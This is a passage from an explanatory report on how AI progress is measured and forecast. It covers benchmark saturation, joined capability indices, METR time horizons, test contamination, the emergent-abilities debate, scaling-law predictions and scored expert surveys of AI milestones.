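Ott and colleagues studied far more benchmarks, 3,765 in language and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more different dates. The team took the 1,079 record curves with at least five entries over at least a year and sorted them by shape:

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
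|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

The second shape could mean that the test has reached its ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. The curves can't show which, because Ott and colleagues had no independent estimate of the highest possible score for most tests and measured each gain against the best result reported so far. Loss of interest is a real possibility, since the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. In the third shape, seen in more than a fifth of the curves, a long period of little change ended in a jump, so forecasters have poor evidence that a task will stay unsolved if all they have is a flat record.

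*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. But corrections can't explain most of a 90-point rise. Neither score is a good measure of the rate of progress, because small gains in ability don't show up in scores near 0%, and even large gains barely raise scores near 100%.

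Hannun (2021) judged in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* that the two most studied speech recognition benchmarks, Switchboard and the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, had saturated. Recognisers had passed the human scores on both, but people still understood speech better in most settings. He concluded that lower error rates on these tests no longer indicated greater practical value.

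### Joining many tests into one scale

A single test covers only a short stretch of the history, but overlapping tests can be joined. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the study. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assume that

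$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. A fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

This invented example has two tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the easy test gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by convention.

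| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 88% | 3 |

The log-odds of A's and B's scores on the easy test are 1 and 2, which are their capabilities. On the hard test, the log-odds are −2 and 0. B scores 50% on the hard test, so the test's difficulty equals B's capability, 2. One unit of capability adds 2 to the log-odds, so the test's slope is 2. C's log-odds on the hard test are 2, so C is one unit above B, at 3. The formula predicts that C would score 95% on the easy test.

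C is as far ahead of B as B is of A. On the easy test alone, progress would seem to have halved, because the gain fell from 15 points to 7. The calculation works only because A and B took both tests. In the real data, models had taken about a fifth of all possible tests, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer results.

The approach assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Predicted and actual scores agreed fairly well on benchmarks with many results, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores give little indication of whether the test is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, and the rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 is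 consistent with this.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. When they allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after.

The evidence for this break was weak at the time. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the doubling that the team had chosen as its threshold for detecting an acceleration. In the team's tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. If someone had given an acceleration a 50% chance, and the method always detected real ones, even a result above the threshold would have raised that probability to only about 72%.

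The slower rate also rests on very little history, because the main analysis starts in 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1.60, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.67 a year later. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of the trend. If so, the small gain over the next year would look like slow growth, and a return to the normal pace would then look like an acceleration.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with different units. These values come from its undated page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and from *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026):

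| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year, at which the index would have risen from GPT-4's 125.8 to only about 153 by September 2026. It actually reached 167, so growth after 2024 was very likely faster than in 2023. This isn't enough to establish whether 2023 was a normal year, or whether the change came in April. The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so there is little sign of further acceleration.

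### METR's time horizon

An index value of 167 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

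$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta=1$, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with an hour of work. It also doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, since the time is the person's.

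METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The speed of growth depends on where the fitted line begins, as it did on Switchboard:

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

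METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time, doubles every 4.2 months. This would be about sevenfold growth a year.

METR's own figures had already suggested an acceleration in 2024, with the doubling time shortening from seven months to four. Ho and colleagues cite this as support for the break they report. However, the two results aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and the two measures are closely correlated. A formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to their scale converts GPT-5's capability into a horizon of about 181 minutes, close to METR's 214.

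By 2026 this measure had reached a ceiling too. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any METR has tested, so the shape of the fitted curve determines the estimate. METR can fix this only by adding longer tasks, and timing skilled people on work that takes days or weeks is expensive.

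### What the indices say about language

Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, none of which covers speech recognition or image captioning, and only one of which covers creative writing. The benchmarks include older language tests such as SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. But recent models get similar scores on these easy tests. Based on the slope and difficulty assigned to WinoGrande, a model at GPT-5's level should score about 93%, and a model one year further along the trend about 96%. The index's recent growth therefore comes mainly from harder tests, many of them in mathematics, programming and reasoning.

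The ranking of models reflects this. o1-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step, has a capability of 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5's 2.09. Yet in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 with a persona was the most convincing model. They didn't test o1-mini, but its lead comes largely from reasoning tests, which give little reason to expect it to converse better than GPT-4.5.

Speech scores have also moved much more slowly than the Epoch index. The best average error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a reduction of 4%, between October 2025 and March 2026. Recognition may really be improving slowly, or errors in the reference transcripts may hide some of the progress. In either case, the index can't replace direct measurements of speech recognition. It is better evidence about understanding and using written language, because a model has to understand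 a mathematics problem before it can solve it. But most of the index's recent gains probably come from improvements in other abilities.

### Contaminated and ageing tests

Contamination can raise scores from one model to the next without any gain in ability. If a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. A successor with the same ability that has memorised half the answers scores 80%.

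Ho and colleagues also checked whether models had been tuned to well-known tests. They compared 9 recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published scores with 10 on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that tuning did not produce most of the rise in the index. But a published score is only a rough sign that a laboratory tuned its model to a test, and the comparison could not detect contamination that affected both groups equally. The speech recognition tests for copied errors were more direct and found strong signs of adaptation.

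Test material also ages. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) showed that web text changes over time. They trained small language models on text from a single year and measured their loss on text from other years. The loss was higher the further apart the two years were, and it rose more when models trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round.

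They then examined 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as news questions, patents and medical papers. They predicted each model's accuracy on one year's examples from its accuracy on examples from earlier years. Older examples gave worse predictions. Suppose a model scores 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72% on examples from five successive years and 70% on examples from the sixth. An undated benchmark would give only the average of the first five scores, 76%, which is 6 points too high as a prediction for the sixth year. The fifth year's score is only 2 points too high. In the real data, using only the latest earlier year reduced the average error by about a third compared with pooling all earlier years. With monthly data, the reduction was about a fifth.

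Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations in more recent scientific papers. Contamination alone should favour older examples, which have had more time to enter the training data, so it can't explain both results.

These findings are about how the same model scores on examples of different ages, not about progress from one model to the next. But they matter for measuring progress because the ranking of two models can change when the examples change. Thomas and colleagues found that when they chose models by the latest yearly scores, they picked one more than two points worse than the best about half as often. With monthly data, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the pooled average did, but it did not help them choose between models, mainly because much of the month-to-month change affected all models alike.

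A test that never changes makes it easy to compare systems from different years, but only on its original material, which for Switchboard is calls from the 1990s. A test with new material each year stays relevant, but a higher score may mean that the questions became easier, not that the systems improved. Researchers can separate the two effects by running older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

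## Predicting abilities from scale

A trend over time, such as the rise of the Epoch index, combines the effects of larger models and better methods. A developer who keeps the method fixed can ask more narrowly what a model will be able to do with ten or a thousand times the training compute. Scaling laws predict loss well, but a score on a single task can stay near zero while the loss falls steadily, and then rise sharply. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real changes in ability or a product of the scoring.

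### Sudden gains on single tasks

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. One of their examples is a task from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The model must add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every answer wrong. Accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

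In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei places GPT-3's jump between the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. By Kaplan's scaling law, that increase in size lowers the loss by only about 5%.

When performance on a task stays flat as models grow, researchers can mistake the cause. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of a word. But PaLM, which kept GPT-3's left-to-right design, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about five times Chinchilla's compute.

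The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. A forecast based on parameter counts alone would have wrongly ranked PaLM below the other two on these tasks.

### Ten tokens in a row

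Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps. An arithmetic answer usually counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens completely right with probability

$$P(\text{whole answer right})=p^L$$

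For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Correct tokens out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

From the second row to the last, the model gets about two more tokens right per answer, but its score rises from 11% to 90%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.5 probability of getting each token right answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

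Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. A question counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens of each answer needed changing. When they kept the exact-match score but added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

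Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the jumps Wei had identified by hand in BIG-Bench involved either exact match or multiple choice. That share partly depends on how often researchers use these two scores, so rescoring the same answers is better evidence. For tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump, the team replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image classifiers that improved steadily, by counting a success only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

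The formula is only approximate, because errors within an answer are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the way researchers measured performance may have produced the jumps reported so far, but they say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replies that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more useful than an answer that is further off. He also shows that the jumps sometimes remain under a smoother measure. On a task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

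Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the dispute over emergent abilities to training for a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The hurdle's height is known in advance, whereas there may be no known way to break a difficult reasoning task into simpler steps until someone has solved it.

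Small forecasting errors matter even when the number of steps is known. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a forecaster predicts that the next model will get each one right with probability 0.99. The predicted success rate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the true probability turns out to be 0.995, the success rate is 61%, so an error of half a percentage point per step becomes an error of 24 points for the task.

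Schaeffer's argument explains why many jumps happen but doesn't always make them predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the study doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when.

### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested the models on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

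On eight datasets, including TriviaQA and WinoGrande, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, a similar collection of Chinese exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss fell below that level, then climbed gradually.

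For both sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (lower is better). Both improved markedly below the same threshold. The Brier score had already been improving above it, but this score can improve without a model knowing more. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 despite knowing no more about the answers.

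This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't cause every flat stretch, but it supports a weaker kind of emergence than a sudden jump, because scores rose gradually once they began to rise. The threshold of 2.2 also can't serve as a general rule, because loss depends on the text and the tokens, so another developer's models could reach the same ability at a different value. Du and colleagues found the threshold only by training models that crossed it.

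Some abilities may require a network of a certain depth. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not remove that limit. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary language models, which can write down intermediate steps and so don't have to do all the work in a single pass through their layers.

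Later work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism of task scores but reports discontinuous changes in internal measurements of small models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such abilities as still hard to predict from smaller models. It also raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady improvement. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

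### Forecasts from smaller models

The best-known forecast of a large model's abilities concerns GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. The first was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted this loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss closely matched the prediction.

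The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute $C$ and fitted

$$-\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible long before a model becomes reliable, since going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

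OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI gives no numerical error for either the loss forecast or the coding forecast.

The coding forecast doesn't show that developers can predict emergent abilities. The formula applies only to problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it would not cover an ability that smaller models lack completely. OpenAI says some abilities remain hard to predict. On one task, Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

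Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an early version of a study by David Owen, covers published models in 11 designs and 36 sizes, whose training compute spans five orders of magnitude. Overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve. The later version, Owen (2024), extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute as those used for the fit. Its predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks.

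| Quantity | Increase in compute | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on program code | 10,000-fold | Small, no figure given |
| GPT-4's coding success, without the hardest problems | 1,000-fold | Small except on the easiest group, no figure given |
| Average score on BIG-Bench Hard | 10-fold | 6 points |
| Score on a single BIG-Bench task | 10-fold | 18 points |

Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on each one, because some of the errors cancel. If a forecaster were off by about 18 points on each of 25 tasks, and the errors were independent, the error in the average would be about 18/√25, or 3.6 points. Real errors cancel less completely, because a model that does better than forecast on one task often does so on similar ones.

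*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) combined benchmark scores for existing models from different developers and reduced them to a few general capabilities. Its method let each family of models differ in how efficiently it turned compute into capability, then used an S-shaped curve to convert capability into a score on a particular task. This predicted scores more accurately than compute alone, which ignores differences in data and training methods. But the forecast requires first measuring the capabilities of the model or of smaller models in the same family.

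In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues also found that the usual power laws for loss could not accurately describe scores on individual tasks. They instead predicted scores in two steps, starting from model size and the amount of data.

Scores on multiple-choice questions are particularly hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and the most probable wrong option 15%, with the rest going to other options and other words. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%, so its answer is wrong even though the correct option has become more likely. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options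 too.

### Language models as forecasters

Another approach is to ask a language model for the forecast. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each one they wrote a description of the test, without its name or any results, and asked other models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The average errors, in points, were:

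| Predictor | Tests from 2023–2024 | Tests from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The average score, every time | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tests with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 predicted results better than every baseline, but an error of 15 points is too large to distinguish a mediocre result from a good one. Memory of published results probably doesn't explain its lead, because on 79 results that Park and colleagues collected from newly released papers, its error was 15.0 points, against 25.5 for always guessing the average. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each, with an error of 19.6 points. That was worse than GPT-5 on the same questions and little better than always guessing the average, which had an error of 21.7. The group was too small to show how well experts do in general.

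The models were better at ranking tests by difficulty than at predicting exact scores. GPT-5 did much better than chance at choosing the harder of two parts of the same benchmark. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores and attributed 32 of them to underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps, as in the ten-token example.

This experiment predicts how known models will do on unfamiliar tests. Forecasting AI progress usually requires predicting how unknown models will do on familiar tests, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

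In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a forecaster could predict the rest of a training curve from its first 20%. They used 682 real training runs and also gave the forecaster each run's settings, a description and parts of the code. They scored the forecasts by skill, which is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. A skill of 0.70 means that the typical error was 30% of the error from repeating the last value.

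| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Public runs, often with few measurements | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Language models had little advantage over a purely numerical method in predicting smooth pretraining curves. Their lead was larger on noisy reinforcement learning rewards, where their knowledge of training methods helped. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, but a numerical method given the same three runs did about as well.

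The language models did best when the early loss curve gave no clue to the outcome. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with and without a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the end of the observed part was right in 46% of pairs. All 36 pairs involved the same change, so the result doesn't show how well the language models would judge other changes.

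No forecaster could reliably tell which runs would fail. Even just before a failure, with 2% of the training budget to go, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one only 73% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the approach to AI agents that try to improve a score by running experiments. Here too, group results were more predictable than individual ones. For a single agent's run, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. For the median result of all the runs on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached skills of 0.33 and 0.34, level with a simple statistical baseline.

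### Loss, averages and single abilities

Loss has been predictable over the widest range of compute, provided the training method stays the same. Average performance across many tasks has been moderately predictable. Owen reports an error of 6 points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 20 months if training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a five-year forecast would require extrapolating across a thousandfold increase, far beyond the range for which he reports this error.

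Researchers have been able to predict individual abilities mainly when smaller models sometimes succeed and there are enough trials to measure how often. If every smaller model does no better than chance, a falling loss is some reason to expect improvement eventually but doesn't show when it will begin. The method used can also change which models have an ability. Wei and colleagues report that writing out intermediate steps improved answers only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, so experiments on small models would have suggested that the method was useless.

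## Forecasts of language abilities and how they turned out

Scaling laws predict what a larger model of a known kind will do. People have also tried to predict when machines would reach particular abilities, and by October 2026 enough of those dates had passed to roughly check the forecasts. The predicted dates were mostly too late for writing, mathematics and programming, and sometimes too early for robots, games and noisy speech. In several cases, whether the forecast was right depends on how one interprets the question.

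### Four language milestones from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 in which researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Of those invited, 21% (352 people) replied, and between 27 and 42 of them estimated a date for each of the four language tasks below. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and noted when the average reached a 50% chance that the task would be feasible.

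| Task | Standard | 50% date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | As good as a typical person, with varied accents and noise | 2024 | Not shown |
| Translation | As good as an untrained bilingual, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Probably reached |
| History essay | High grades in high school, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Probably reached early |
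| Bestseller | A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 2049 | Not shown |

The transcription date was probably too early. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 made almost twice as many errors as people did in real noise. In 2026, the best of 15 leading systems still had an error rate of 28% with a distant microphone and loud noise, though that study didn't test human listeners. A typical person would do worse than a professional transcriber, so the systems might still do better than typical people in a direct comparison.

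Translation is an easier case because the standard is the performance of an untrained bilingual person. Within months of the survey, Google's new system came close to human translators on simple, isolated sentences, and Transformers soon improved on it. But the milestone covers most types of text.

By 2020, readers could hardly tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, so a laboratory could probably have produced a good school essay well before 2026. The condition about plagiarism detectors is ambiguous. Software that looks for copied passages would rarely flag newly generated text, but detectors of machine writing can identify text from ordinary prompted models. Such a detector missed most of the text from the fine-tuned model in Chakrabarty's experiment, so the milestone is achievable under either interpretation.

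Expert readers in the same experiment slightly preferred that model's passages to human ones, but short passages are weak evidence of how well it would write a novel. Sales also depend on publicity and the author's name, while the survey question was only about whether the text would be good enough.

### Scoring all 32 tasks

The fairest test scores many forecasts at once, since an event can come a few years before or after its 50% date without making that forecast wrong. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked what machines had publicly achieved by about five and a half years after the survey. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the tasks. Lower scores are better, and giving every event a 50% chance scores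 0.25.

The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.19. Levermore estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were. The score would have been 0.26 if every predicted wait had been multiplied by 1.5, and 0.27 if every wait had been divided by 1.5. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

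Errors in both directions offset each other in the average. Levermore found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. In 2016 the median forecast for a robot that folds laundry as well as a shop employee was 5.6 years, shorter than for any of the four language tasks, while the median for publishable mathematical research was 43 years.

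Levermore's judgements were partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. One task was to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. A commenter on a forum copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, describes an initial disagreement about this task. Language models could write the program, but they had seen many sorting routines in their training data, which the task's wording seems to rule out.

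### How the dates moved

The forecast for writing a bestseller changed the most of the four language tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a median of 2034 from a 2019 survey, compared with 2059 from the 2016 survey, though Grace and colleagues had published 2049 for the 2016 survey. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. Nine people answered one version of the translation question in 2019, and their estimates of the time until a 50% chance of success ranged from 1 to 200 years.

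*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. None of the four language milestones is on its list of tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years. Researchers now gave AI at least an even chance of writing a bestseller by about 2033, some 16 years earlier than the date forecast in 2016. Forecasts for the 32 original tasks had changed little since 2022. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

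Forecasts of general ability moved much more. The survey has two questions about it. One asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other asks when they could do so for every occupation. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper:

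| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should move their dates later about as often as they move them earlier. The date for every task moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total, which suggests that the first forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. But three revisions are limited evidence, and researchers may also have reacted to the publicity around ChatGPT.

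The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers in 2024 were 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. It may come from the wording, or from respondents considering specific jobs, such as surgeon, before answering about all occupations. In 2023, a different change of wording had a large effect on forecasts of when machines would do every task. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a wait of 17 years, while those who gave the chance within 10, 20 or 40 years implied a wait of 34 years. The published date averages the two groups, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves takes further judgement.

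The samples may also be biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field. The 2024 edition of the survey is probably also biased in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at academic conferences.

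### Hannun's forecasts for speech recognition

Hannun published nine forecasts for 2030 in August 2021, and admitted that many would prove wrong. Four years remain, so any score is provisional.

| Forecast for 2030 | Evidence by October 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognisers routinely use models pretrained without labels | The most accurate open English systems contain pretrained language models | Largely right |
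| Most recognition runs on the user's device | Benchmarks don't measure this | Open |
| Training on the device is much more common | Benchmarks don't measure this | Open |
| Sparse models are a key research direction | They play little part in the leading designs | Open |
| Work on lowering WER on common benchmarks fizzles out | Dozens of models compete on a public leaderboard | Wrong so far |
| Recognisers output a graph of possible transcripts for other programs | New designs feed sound vectors directly to a language model | Right about the need, wrong about the form |
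| Personalised models are commonplace | Benchmarks don't measure this | Open |
| Software does 99% of transcription | Some large projects already exceed this | Open, but plausible |
| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | Language models improved very quickly | Probably wrong |

Hannun was right about pretraining, but he had in mind models that learn from unlabelled sound. The pretrained part of the leading English systems is instead a language model.

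He argued that recognisers running on phones would keep recordings private, respond faster and work without a connection. This requires small models, and he expected sparse ones, in which most of the weights are zero, to help most. Storing each weight in one bit instead of eight could make a model at most eight times smaller. He based the forecast about personalisation on two earlier studies. In one, giving a recogniser the user's contact list raised the share of names it got right from 2.4% to 73.5%. In the other, adapting recognisers to individuals with speech disorders cut errors by 64%.

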